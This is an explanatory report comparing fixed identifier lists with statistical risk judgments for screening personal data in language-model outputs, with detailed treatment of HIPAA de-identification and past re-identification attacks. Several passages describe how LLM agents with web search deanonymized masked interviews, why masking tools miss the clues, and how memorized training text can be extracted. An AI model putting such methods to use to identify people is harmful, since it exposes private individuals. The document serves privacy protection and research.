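# Rule lists versus statistical risk judgments for stopping sensitive data in model outputs

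## What a model can disclose and two ways of screening it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Much of that writing concerns real people, and so do many of the documents that users and companies later give the model, such as emails, clinical notes and customer files. The model's answers can therefore disclose personal information to people who should not have it. To prevent this, developers screen text for sensitive content before the model receives it or before the user reads the answer.

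There are two kinds of test for deciding what to screen out. A rule list is a fixed set of categories or patterns, such as names, telephone numbers and record numbers, that are removed or blocked whatever the context. A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely a release is to identify someone or reveal something about them, which the person responsible compares with a limit. This choice predates language models. The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US regulation on health data, offers both a list of 18 identifiers and a statistical alternative. Official statistical agencies have worked on the underlying problem for even longer, and NIST, the US standards institute, counted four decades of such research in its 2023 guidance on government data.

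### Three routes of disclosure

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts privacy incidents involving language models into five types. One type, the exposure of whole chat transcripts through a provider's security breach or terms of service, bypasses the model's output, so screening answers could not stop it. The other four reduce to three routes: memorized training text, data in the prompt, and indirect disclosure.

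Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular passages of its training text, as opposed to general patterns such as grammar. Extraction is obtaining those passages by querying the model. In pretraining, the initial phase, the model processes a huge amount of mostly public text. Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have overestimated the danger of memorization in this phase, because a passage that occurs only a few times in that text seldom comes back word for word. They worry more about fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts the model to a task by training it several times on a smaller collection. According to results they cite, fine-tuning typically raises memorization rates from a baseline of 0–5% to 60–75%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own clinical notes takes the larger of these two risks.

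Even a verbatim match does not prove that a model stored the text. A model can complete a list of the months without having stored any page that contains one. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes testing the same string on another model with different training data. If that model does equally well, the string was predictable from context, and its appearance is no evidence of storage. Simple counts of reproduced text therefore overstate the privacy problem, but the problem remains. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, point out that nobody can currently guarantee that a sensitive passage in the training data will stay unmemorized, and one reproduction is enough to harm the person it describes.

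A model can leak data from its prompt without having memorized it. The prompt may include earlier conversations, stored facts about the user, or retrieved documents, and the model can copy from any of them. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of medical history appearing in a loan application. The benchmark *HEAMS* (2026) measured such leaks over 729 tasks, in which 1,914 facts should have stayed private. When the user's facts were in the prompt, 51% of the private ones appeared in the output, compared with 1% when there were no stored facts. A memory system that recalled facts only when a task needed them reduced the leak rate to 17%, but it also reduced the share of permitted facts supplied from 97% to 57%.

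These leaks are hard for any fixed rule to prevent because the same fact can belong in one message but not in another. A referral letter, for example, needs the medical history that a loan application should omit. *It Takes Two* (2026) draws that conclusion from a test in which a user's details accumulate over successive tasks. After 48 tasks, an unmodified small model had improperly disclosed about 26% of those details at least once.

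Indirect disclosure means revealing who someone is, or a fact about them, without stating a name or anything else that identifies the person on its own. Either a reader or a model may combine the details that reveal this information. After Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications. These matches revealed the publications' authors and, in some cases, the interviewee.

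In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so the right answers were known in advance. They used a standard tool to mask names and similar items in a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had already traced to the right person. The masking changed 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still found the person in 85.3% of the interviews. People who advertise themselves online are easier to find than most, so this figure is a poor guide to the rate for the general population. The reason the masking failed applies more widely, however. The clues lay in ordinary phrasing, such as a role together with a project and a span of years, which gave the tool little to mask.

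A disclosure can also combine these routes. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, named 15–28% of Wen and Li's interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training. A model may reveal a patient's identity by reciting a memorized case note, even if someone has removed every name from it.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a name or social security number, points to one person by itself. Indirect identifiers (the older term is quasi-identifiers), such as birth date, occupation and town, do so only in combination. Sweeney (2002) reported in *k-anonymity* that three ordinary details, five-digit postal code, gender and date of birth, were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* that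 a later analysis of the same census put the share at 61%.

Engineers usually speak of personally identifiable information (PII), a term whose scope varies. The US government's definition covers information that can distinguish or trace a person "either alone or when combined with other information", so it includes indirect identifiers. But the software that engineers call a PII filter mostly looks for direct ones.

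Sweeney's k-anonymity turns the danger of combinations into a number. Take a table with one row per person, and let Q be the set of columns that an outsider could match against some other source. For each row, count the rows that have the same values in every column of Q, including the row itself. The table satisfies k-anonymity if every count is at least k. Six invented patients show how this works:

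| Patient | Age | Sex | Area | Occupation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–49 | F | North | Teacher | Asthma |
| 2 | 40–49 | F | North | Teacher | Diabetes |
| 3 | 40–49 | F | North | Beekeeper | Epilepsy |
| 4 | 60–69 | M | South | Driver | Kidney failure |
| 5 | 60–69 | M | South | Driver | Kidney failure |
| 6 | 60–69 | M | South | Driver | Kidney failure |

Suppose an outsider can find out age, sex and area but not occupation. The rows then form two groups of three, and k is 3. A neighbor who knows that a certain woman in her forties is among the northern patients cannot tell which row is hers. If the neighbor also knows that she is a beekeeper, only one row matches and k drops to 1. The table is the same, but we now assume that the outsider knows more. Sweeney conceded that a data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows.

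The three drivers match one another in every column, so k stays at 3 for them, but they also share a diagnosis. Anyone who knows that a man of this description is in the table learns that he has kidney failure, even without learning which row is his. Statisticians call this attribute disclosure, as distinct from identity disclosure, and *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) states that k-anonymity does not protect against it. Revealing the medical history in the loan application is also attribute disclosure, since the bank already knows who the applicant is.

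Each additional detail about a person shrinks the group of people who match the description. Weatherhead and colleagues simulated doctors describing a patient to a chatbot step by step, using 133,262 synthetic records and no details from the 18 HIPAA identifier categories. The patient's decade of age left a median of about 13,700 matching records. By the seventh or eighth detail, the median was below ten. Of 5,000 sampled patients, 79.9% ended up in a group smaller than five, typically after seven details, or after four when the rarest came first. To identify a patient, an attacker would still need the transcript and a database to compare it with. But a check that handles one message at a time cannot detect this accumulation of details, which can also occur across a series of answers from a model.

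### What a filter can and cannot reach

An output filter is software that checks a model's answer before the user sees it, then passes it, masks parts of it or blocks it. Because the filter works on finished text, it can catch a telephone number equally well whether the number came from the training data, the prompt or a retrieved document.

Filtering outputs does not change the model. If the model has memorized a patient's record, the record remains extractable no matter how often the filter blocks it, and anyone who has the model's parameters can run it without the filter. Wen and Li warn that a provider's safeguards may not remain in place once other people deploy an open-weight model on their own machines.

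Developers can act earlier by scrubbing the training data, which means removing sensitive items from it. A model cannot memorize a telephone number that it never received. Developers can also remove duplicate passages, which reduces memorization, although Krčo and colleagues cite evidence that models still memorize across passages that are only loosely alike. Training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output, provides a formal guarantee but often makes the model considerably less useful. None of these methods protects a document that a user later pastes into the prompt. Scrubbing also requires somebody to decide what counts as sensitive, just as filtering outputs does.

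### The criterion, not the technique

The difference between the two approaches can be put exactly. Let x be a text. Under a rule list with categories C, the text fails if any stretch of x belongs to a category in C. Under a risk judgment with limit t, the text fails if

P(someone identifies a person | x, B) > t,

where B stands for whatever a recipient may already know or be able to look up. A fuller version adds the probability of learning a sensitive fact about someone. If the recipient can narrow the text down to k equally likely people, the probability of picking the right one is 1/k, so a minimum value of k is a simple kind of risk limit.

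The rule list's test does not include B. It also does not cover combinations of details unless someone has written them into the list, so five details that pass separately also pass together. A risk judgment takes account of both, but it is harder to carry out because someone must estimate B, and two competent people may estimate it differently. With a clear list, they should reach the same verdict, and an auditor can check it afterward.

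Machine learning can enforce a rule list, so using it does not make a screening method a statistical risk judgment. Named entity recognition (NER), the standard first pass in anonymizing text, uses a trained model to mark spans that fall into listed categories such as names, places and dates. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), is a sophisticated example. It uses the surrounding words to distinguish a private person's details from public information, but it still sorts what it finds into eight fixed categories: persons, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. An example in OpenAI's model card replaces a man's name, street address and telephone number with labels and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

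Such a filter estimates the probability that a span is, say, a private address, not the probability that a reader could work out who lives there. OpenAI acknowledges this and states that Privacy Filter is not an anonymization tool. However, the same kind of detection can be used to meet a risk criterion. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from NER and keeps masking the most revealing terms until the text reaches a chosen level of k-anonymity.

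### The organ builder

Imagine that a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant about a treatment, and that the answer includes this invented passage:

> A comparable patient was a pipe-organ builder in his forties from a small town. He developed stiff-person syndrome a few months after the birth of his triplets and could walk unaided again after a year of immunotherapy.

There is no name here, no date, no place name and no record number. Privacy Filter's eight categories offer nothing to match.

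A rough estimate of the risk gives a very different result. Suppose that stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, affects one person in a million, so that a country of 60 million has 60 patients. Suppose also that one person in 10,000 builds organs. If the trade and the illness are unrelated, the expected number of organ builders with the disease is 60/10,000, or 0.006. A reader who learns that one exists can be nearly certain that there is no other, even without knowing about the town or the triplets.

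Uniqueness alone does not reveal a name, but the triplets might, because a local newspaper could well have announced their birth. A cousin or a colleague could identify the person without searching. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* (Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman, 2026) warns doctors about such readers and advises them to assess the risk across the whole manuscript, since occupation, location, family circumstances and diagnosis can together reveal a patient. A summary of federal guidance by the TMA Privacy Office (2014), part of the US military health system, likewise mentions occupation, rare clinical events and a family tie between the patient and the recipient.

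The passage could have come from notes on which the hospital fine-tuned the model or from a chart that the assistant had just retrieved, and the words would be the same. Whether rule lists or risk judgments better resist indirect disclosure is therefore a separate question from which better resists the leakage of memorized training data, and the answers may differ. An ordinary list of identifiers does not catch the description of the organ builder, while a risk judgment stops the passage only if whoever makes it has thought of the newspaper and the cousin. Neither method checks for memorized text by referring to the training data. A list flags a telephone number whether the model recited it or made it up, and both methods allow a recited paragraph that contains no listed item and identifies nobody.

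## The HIPAA Privacy Rule: a list and a risk test in one law

US health-data law lets a hospital choose between a rule list and a risk judgment. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. The rule binds "covered entities" (health plans, claims clearinghouses and most health care providers) and the contractors who handle data for them. It limits what they may do with protected health information (PHI), which is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or that someone could reasonably use to identify them.

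De-identified information is not PHI, and the Privacy Rule does not limit its use or disclosure. Section 164.514 of the federal regulations, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR), sets the conditions for de-identification. Under paragraph (a), there must be no reasonable basis to believe that anyone can use the information to identify an individual. Either of the two methods in paragraph (b) meets this standard. Safe Harbor is a rule list with two conditions that call for judgment, and Expert Determination is a risk judgment by a qualified person. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explained both methods in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). It still lists the guidance as final, under a disclaimer that such documents lack the force of law.

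### Safe Harbor

A covered entity that uses Safe Harbor must remove 18 categories of identifier for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must remove a daughter's telephone number, for example, but it may keep the names of doctors.

| Group | Number of categories | What the covered entity removes |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | All names |
| Places | 1 | Every geographic unit smaller than a state, except some three-digit ZIP codes |
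| Dates and high ages | 1 | Every part of a date except the year; ages over 89 |
| Contact and online addresses | 5 | Telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses |
| Assigned numbers | 7 | Social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers; vehicle and device identifiers |
| Physical likeness | 2 | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints; full-face photographs and comparable images |
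| Catch-all | 1 | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

Most of these are direct identifiers. Places and dates are indirect identifiers, and the rule sets thresholds for them. A covered entity may keep the first three digits of a five-digit US ZIP code, which mark a larger region, if that region has more than 20,000 people according to current census data. Otherwise it must replace them with 000. Based on the 2000 census, 17 three-digit codes did not meet this threshold.

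Ages over 89 go into a single category of "90 or older", and a year of birth that would reveal such an age has to change as well. The HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the example of a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010, whose year of birth becomes "on or before 1920". The age and population thresholds are both risk judgments. Few people reach 90 or live in the smallest regions, so either fact makes a person easier to identify. The drafters made these judgments once for everybody, so whoever applies the list only has to look up a number.

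Fragments of a listed item also count, so the hospital must remove a patient's initials and the last four digits of a social security number. Paragraph (c) lets a hospital label each record with a code so that it can find the patient later, but the hospital must not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. The hospital therefore could not create the code by running a social security number through a public hash function, which turns any input into a fixed scrambled string. A recipient could hash every possible number and look for the match.

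### Where the list needs judgment

The eighteenth category covers any unique identifying number, characteristic or code that the other 17 miss. Numbers and codes, such as the clinical trial record numbers and barcodes the office mentions, are fairly easy to recognize. A characteristic can be anything that distinguishes an individual and allows identification, such as the occupation "current President of State University". Nobody can list all such facts in advance, so someone has to read the record and decide whether a detail applies to only one person.

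Even after the covered entity removes all 18 categories, the information fails the other condition if the entity has "actual knowledge" that someone could use what remains, alone or in combination with other information, to identify a patient. This condition brings outside knowledge, the B of the earlier formula, into the rule list, but only what the covered entity is aware of.

HHS Office for Civil Rights defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and gives four examples of information that fails:

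- A record gives a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Almost any further detail, such as age or state of residence, would identify the patient.
- A researcher on the hospital's staff will receive data that include a relative, and could recognize the relative from a complicated series of operations.
- A patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the hospital knows that the press reported it.
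- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or an algorithm for identifying the patients.

In the first three, the office reasons that the hospital "must have concluded" that identification was possible. A hospital therefore cannot claim ignorance when that possibility is obvious.

Knowing about published re-identification studies does not amount to actual knowledge, because the office does not expect a covered entity to presume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. So a hospital whose staff had read Wen and Li's results on masked interviews could probably still release its own masked notes under Safe Harbor. If the staff ran the same attack on those notes and it worked, the hospital would have actual knowledge and could not release them. The condition therefore gives cautious institutions a reason to test their data, though careless ones have a reason to avoid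 a test that could block release.

Free text makes the problem worse. The regulation applies equally to labeled database fields and to a doctor's prose, and it requires removing a listed identifier wherever it is recognizable as one. But prose is often ambiguous. For example, "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. In one of the office's examples, an intake note contains only the words "Newark, NJ", which might refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. The hospital may leave the phrase in. In another, the note describes the patient as executive vice president of the state university, and the hospital must remove that description. Software that looks for place names but not occupations would remove "Newark, NJ" and leave the job title in.

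The office acknowledges that an account of a patient's history and way of life may give enough context to readily identify them. An organization must remove more than the listed items only if it actually knows that the remaining information could identify the patient. A later New York study measured how much a language model can infer from notes after identifiers are removed.

### Expert Determination

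Expert Determination requires a person with knowledge and experience of accepted statistical and scientific methods for de-identifying data. This expert must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could use the information, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify someone. The expert must document the methods and results that justify this conclusion, and the Office for Civil Rights can ask to see them.

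In the earlier formula, the regulation defines B as the anticipated recipient's outside knowledge but gives no figure for the limit t. The HHS Office for Civil Rights confirms that no single numerical level of risk qualifies everywhere, because the same data may be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. It also prescribes no value of k for k-anonymity. (Regulators of published clinical trial reports later adopted a numerical limit of 0.09.) An expert doesn't need a particular degree or certificate. Two experts could therefore set different limits for the same data and both comply.

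The wording covers only identifying a person. It sets no limit on attribute disclosure, the risk that the three drivers with kidney failure ran.

The office describes three principles for judging how much a detail contributes to the risk. Replicability is whether the detail stays the same for the person over time, as a birth date does but a blood glucose reading does not. Data source availability is whether the recipient can get a source that contains both the detail and the person's name. Birth, death and marriage registries often contain demographic details, but laboratory results seldom leave the health system with a name attached. Distinguishability is how far the detail sets the person apart from others. The risk is greatest when all three are high. A set of laboratory values may be unique to one patient and still be nearly useless to an outsider who has no named source to match it with.

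Two estimates illustrate distinguishability. The combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents. The combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over 50%, in line with the estimates given earlier. Safe Harbor permits only the first combination, so its date and ZIP rules reduce the share of unique residents by a factor of more than a thousand. In a country of 300 million, 0.04% is still 120,000 people. That figure also assumes that the recipient has only those three details, but Safe Harbor usually leaves occupation, diagnosis and family circumstances in the data too.

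To identify the person in a unique record, the recipient also needs a source that contains names and a way to match the two. Sweeney had all three when she used a voter list to find the Massachusetts governor's hospital record. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might judge the same data riskier in North Carolina, whereas a rule list would treat it the same in both states.

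When population figures are missing, the expert can assume that anyone unique in the dataset is also unique in the population. Suppose a dataset contains one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. An expert who cannot find out that number treats him as unique and recommends deleting his record. This removes a fairly safe record, but it errs on the side of caution.

An expert who finds too much risk can change the data and measure the risk again. Suppression deletes a value or a whole record. Generalization replaces a value with a broader one, such as an age band. Perturbation replaces a value with a different one of the same precision, such as an age one or two years off. The expert may also consider a contract in which the recipient promises not to identify anyone.

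The regulation does not require certificates to expire, but some experts set a time limit because computing power and the supply of outside data change. When a certificate expires, data already released do not automatically lose their status, but an expert should review any later release to the same recipient. Language models with web search are a good reason for such a limit. Li used them to trace interviews to particular scientists, a task that an expert writing in 2012 could have assumed would take a skilled person many hours.

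### Why the rule offers both

The HHS Office for Civil Rights describes Safe Harbor as a simple way for covered entities to decide whether information is adequately de-identified. A small clinic can follow it without hiring a statistician and know in advance most of what it must remove. Expert Determination comes from the work of official statistical agencies. When HHS published the original rule, it referred to the principles of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a government body for those agencies.

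Safe Harbor is simple, but it removes useful information. Researchers who study seasonal influenza need the month of each admission, and Safe Harbor leaves them only the year. An expert can instead keep some details and make others less precise. In one of the office's examples, an expert prepares two versions of the same data. One has five-year age bands and detailed locations that Safe Harbor would not allow, and the other has ages in days and coarse locations. A hospital may share both if the expert finds that nobody could merge them to identify a patient.

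The office concedes that both methods leave some risk of identification, which it calls very small but not zero. Expert Determination requires someone to establish that the risk is very small for the data at hand, while Safe Harbor assumes this for data in general, an assumption that can be wrong for unusual text.

### The organ builder under each method

Suppose that the hospital whose assistant described the organ builder with triplets also lets outside doctors use it, and treats the answer as de-identified.

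None of the first 17 Safe Harbor categories applies. The text names no place, "in his forties" is well below 90, and "a few months after the birth" contains no calendar date, though a reader could work out roughly when the illness began if a newspaper reported the birth. It is arguable whether the 18th category, the catch-all for other unique identifiers, applies. Building organs is a rare trade, but many people practice it, whereas a university has only one president. Only the combination of details is unique, and a hospital could argue that no single "characteristic" in the description is unique.

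The remaining test is actual knowledge. The passage fails if someone responsible for the release remembers the newspaper story about the triplets, because the case then resembles the office's example of the multiple birth. Otherwise it probably passes. So the same words could be PHI at one hospital and de-identified at another, even though the cousin who reads them would recognize the patient in both cases.

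An expert would begin with the details that an outsider could look up. The triplets and the trade are both stable facts, and both could appear in public next to the man's name. The earlier assumptions gave 6,000 organ builders in a country of 60 million. Suppose also that one person in 10,000 is a parent of triplets and that this has nothing to do with trade. The expected number of other organ builders with triplets is then 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. If the actual number varies around that average as a Poisson distribution, someone who lists all the organ builders with triplets and picks one at random finds the patient with probability

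(1 − e^−0.6)/0.6 ≈ 0.75.

The age and the small town would raise that further. No reasonable expert would call a risk of 75% very small.

The expert could then cut the passage to "A man in his forties with stiff-person syndrome could walk unaided again after a year of immunotherapy." If half of the country's 60 patients are men and a quarter of those are in their forties, seven or eight people fit this description. It would help identify the patient only if someone had a list of people with the disease, and few outsiders do. If the expert still thought the risk too high, dropping the age would raise the number to 30. The doctor who asked about the treatment loses almost no useful information, since neither the organs nor the triplets affect the therapy.

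### From one dataset to a stream of answers

Both methods suit data that somebody prepares and examines before handing it over, whereas an assistant produces text that nobody at the hospital has read. Software can check each answer for Safe Harbor's 17 specific categories, but the catch-all category needs a human reader. The actual-knowledge test depends on what the covered entity knows, which is hard to establish if its staff never see the answer. The 2012 guidance predates such systems and does not settle the question.

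Separate answers can also reveal more when combined, as the details did in Weatherhead and colleagues' simulated conversations. Each message there passed the list, and the whole transcript would also pass the list's specific categories. Expert Determination handles this better in principle. The HHS Office for Civil Rights requires an expert who approves several datasets to make sure that nobody can combine them with one another or with earlier versions. An assistant would therefore have to record what each user has already learned about each patient, and two users could still pool their answers.

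The anticipated recipient is also harder to specify. A hospital that sends a dataset to a university knows who will get it and can ask for a contract. A public chatbot's users can include people who know the patient, such as a cousin. Users also choose the questions, so someone who suspects they know who the patient is can ask whether the patient had children. An expert would have to consider what a determined user could extract, as well as what the assistant usually says.

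In its guidance on how long a determination lasts, the office refers to a dataset "or the method that generated such a data set", so an expert might be able to certify the process that produces the assistant's answers instead of a dataset. The certificate could cover which records the assistant may retrieve, how many details it may give about one patient, what the output filter removes and when someone must test the process again. This extends the guidance, and the office has not said that it would accept such a certificate.

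How the Privacy Rule applies to memorized training data depends on whether the data was de-identified before training. If a hospital de-identifies its notes under Safe Harbor and then fine-tunes a model on them, the notes are no longer PHI, and the Privacy Rule does not limit what the model later reproduces from them. That would include the organ builder's story, if it had passed. If the hospital trains the model on the original notes, any passage the model reproduces still has to meet the standard before the hospital can treat it as de-identified. De-identified information becomes PHI again if a covered entity that holds it identifies its subject.

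### The law in December 2026

The large set of Privacy Rule amendments that HHS published on November 19, 2026 appears to leave Safe Harbor and Expert Determination unchanged, since none of the three accounts of it cited here mentions de-identification. HHS had last amended section 164.514, which sets out both methods, in 2013, according to the eCFR text of July 2026. The new amendments take effect on January 19, 2027. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit agency, GAO, says they are meant to improve patients' access to records, support care coordination and reduce burdens. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes a new 15-day deadline for giving patients their records and new definitions for electronic records and health apps. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) also lists free access through patient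 portals and the end of the signed form acknowledging a privacy notice.

One amendment may still affect an expert's risk calculation. Gayed reports that covered entities will be able to give identifiable records to social services agencies and community organizations without the patient's authorization, to coordinate that patient's care. More organizations will then hold identifiable health information, and an expert may have to count some of them among the anticipated recipients who could match de-identified records to patients.

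HIPAA does not cover most health apps. For example, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law center at Harvard, the law protects a prescription list at the pharmacy but not in a discount app. S. 3097, a Senate bill that has not become law, would create privacy rules for such companies. The U.S. Senate's record of the bill, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026), shows that the Senate's health committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026, and reported it with an amendment on August 4.

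Section 8 of the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* would direct HHS to set "unified national standards" for de-identifying the health information that the bill covers, according to the Senate HELP Committee's section-by-section summary. Section 7 would direct HHS to issue guidance that applies HIPAA's "minimum necessary" principle to health data used for artificial intelligence. Under that principle, an organization should use or disclose no more information than a purpose requires. Neither entry in the summary gives a numerical limit or specifies whether to use a list or a risk test.

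The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025), was more specific. It would have given HHS one year to write standards at least as strong as the two existing methods, and required it to cover privacy-enhancing technologies as a way of creating de-identified data. These details may have changed, because the committee has since replaced that text, and Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) notes revisions to the privacy, security and enforcement provisions.

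The original section 8 also contained a condition that neither HIPAA method has. Information would count as de-identified only if the recipient agreed in writing not to re-identify anyone and to require the same promise from any later recipient. A university that receives a dataset can easily sign such an agreement. With a chatbot, every user would have to accept it before reading the first answer, and the agreement still would not stop a cousin from recognizing the organ builder without trying to.

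## Attempts to re-identify released patient records

Safe Harbor treats a record without the 18 identifiers as hard to trace, while an expert's certificate rests on an estimate of how hard the record is to trace. Researchers have tested both kinds of protection, and many weaker ones, by trying to name the patients in tables of records without names. They usually use a linkage attack, which joins the table to a source of names through details that both share. A match is a guess until someone who knows the patient's true identity confirms it, because either source may contain errors and the source with names may omit another person with the same details.

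### The governor of Massachusetts

The best-known attack used hospital data on about 135,000 people, including state employees, that the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission shared in the 1990s. The commission had removed names and addresses but left each patient's full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney (2015), in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, recalls how she tested this protection on William Weld, then the governor. Weld lived in Cambridge, so she bought the city's list of 54,805 voters for $20. Only one voter and only one medical record matched Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code. When HHS wrote the Privacy Rule, it cited Sweeney's Cambridge research as evidence that birth dates and ZIP codes put patients at risk of re-identification.

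Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, disputes that the voter list proved the match. Cambridge had about 99,000 residents, so the list left out 45% of them. A man who had never registered to vote could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the probability that none of the other 173 shared Weld's is

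(364/365)^173 ≈ 0.62.

With 150 men, the lowest number that Barth-Jones considers likely, the probability is 0.66. He concludes that the voter list alone gave at best a two-in-three chance of being right.

This estimate is too low because it includes every man of that age in the ZIP code, although the voter list had already shown that no other registered man there had Weld's birthday. Only an unregistered man could have shared it. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of the city's adults were not on the list. If that rate held for the 174 men, about 61 were unregistered, and the probability that none of them shared the birthday is (364/365)^61, or about 0.85.

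Barth-Jones is more convincing when he argues that Sweeney did not need the voter list. Weld had collapsed on stage at a college graduation in May 1996. Television stations replayed the scene, and newspapers named the hospital, some of the tests and the diagnosis, influenza. Anyone who had followed the news could have recognized the record. An attacker who knows that a certain person is in a dataset needs only a description that fits one record there, but a stranger who starts from the record has to rule out everyone else in the population, and nobody has a complete list of them. The governor's case is therefore weak evidence of what strangers can do, but better evidence of what employers, neighbors and relatives can do, since they often know that someone was in hospital and roughly when.

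Safe Harbor would have stopped the voter-list attack, because it would have reduced Weld's birth date to a year and his ZIP code to its first three digits, which covered a region of 1.25 million people. Barth-Jones counts about 7,300 men of Weld's age there and finds that no resident had a unique combination of birth year and sex.

### Fourteen attacks and their average

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 attacks that had identified people. Eleven of the 14 gave the size of the dataset, and in these the attackers identified 26% of the records on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 48%. For health data alone the average was 34%, with an interval from 0 to 74%. Six attacks involved health data, and someone verified the matches in all six:

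| Health data | What the holder removed | Attacker | People identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts insurance records | Names and addresses | Researcher | 1 of 135,000 |
| Illinois cancer registry | Everything except cancer type, ZIP code and date of diagnosis | Expert witness | 18 of 20 |
| Maps of patients' homes | No proper de-identification | Researchers | 79% of 550 |
| Canadian records cited in a court case | Direct identifiers, possibly more | Broadcaster | 1 (total unknown) |
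| Canadian prescription records | Direct identifiers | Researcher | 1 of 3,510 |
| US hospital admissions | Safe Harbor identifiers | Researchers | 2 of 15,000 |

Two of these attacks identified most of the patients and three identified almost nobody, so the average of 34% describes none of them. El Emam and colleagues used a statistical method that gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones when results differ this widely, so a study of 20 cancer patients counts about as much as one of 135,000 insured people. Adding up the records instead gives roughly 457 people identified out of 154,000, or 0.3%. That figure is also misleading because it counts the governor's case as one success in 135,000, although Sweeney looked for one person and found him.

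Re-identification rates also depend on how much detail the attacker could see. *A linear programming model for preserving privacy when disclosing patient spatial information* reports that an attack identified 79% of 550 patients from a map of the quality that journals print, but 26% from a coarser map made for a presentation.

El Emam and colleagues put more weight on the fact that 12 of the 14 attacks used data that met neither HIPAA standard. The internet company AOL, for example, replaced its users' names with code numbers but published their searches unchanged. New York Times reporters traced one woman, whose searches included her town and her own name. Netflix released film ratings with their dates, which Safe Harbor does not allow. Such attacks show that removing names is not enough, but they do not test Safe Harbor or Expert Determination.

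One of the two exceptions comes close to testing a risk judgment. Before a sample of UK census records was released, statisticians had studied it in detail and documented a very low risk. Researchers then compared the sample with a household survey and found 219 pairs of records that seemed to match uniquely and 112 cases with two candidates. The Office for National Statistics, which knew the identities, confirmed eight matches. The reviewers could not work out what share of the sample this represented, but the small number confirmed shows why apparent matches need to be verified.

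Unpublished attacks could shift the averages in either direction. The review excluded any study that identified nobody, which raises the averages. Attackers may also avoid well-protected data, and journals may be less interested in low success rates, which would have the same effect. But the averages could also be too low, because thieves will not publish their successes and hospitals may not disclose weaknesses they find in their own data. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a success rate of 10% would significantly lower the overall average, while 65 with a rate of 30% would raise it. They considered it plausible that this many unpublished studies exist.

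Sweeney gives examples of successful re-identifications that stayed hidden. She was the expert witness in the Illinois case, and the court sealed her method. More than 20 academic publications rejected her work on the governor's record and related analyses. By her account, computer science journals wanted a technical solution along with each attack, and health policy journals feared the results would discourage data sharing.

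Both sides have interests in the outcome. The review's authors all advised governments and companies on de-identification. Four years later, *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in the same business. Sweeney built a reputation on successful attacks. She published several later ones in *Technology Science*, a journal she edited, although she withdrew from the review of her papers on state hospital data. These interests are a reason to prefer results that an outsider has checked, though they don't establish whether the numbers are right.

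### The test of Safe Harbor records

The lowest well-documented rate, 0.00013, comes from a single experiment. Barth-Jones describes how the US government's health IT office, part of HHS, assembled a team of statisticians in 2011. They took about 15,000 admission records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system, covering 2004 to 2009, and removed the Safe Harbor identifiers. The team then acted as an intruder who buys an expensive commercial database of named people instead of a cheap voter list. The hospital system compared the suspected matches with its own records and confirmed two. Under the most cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, the team put the risk below 0.22%, or fewer than about 33 of the 15,000 patients.

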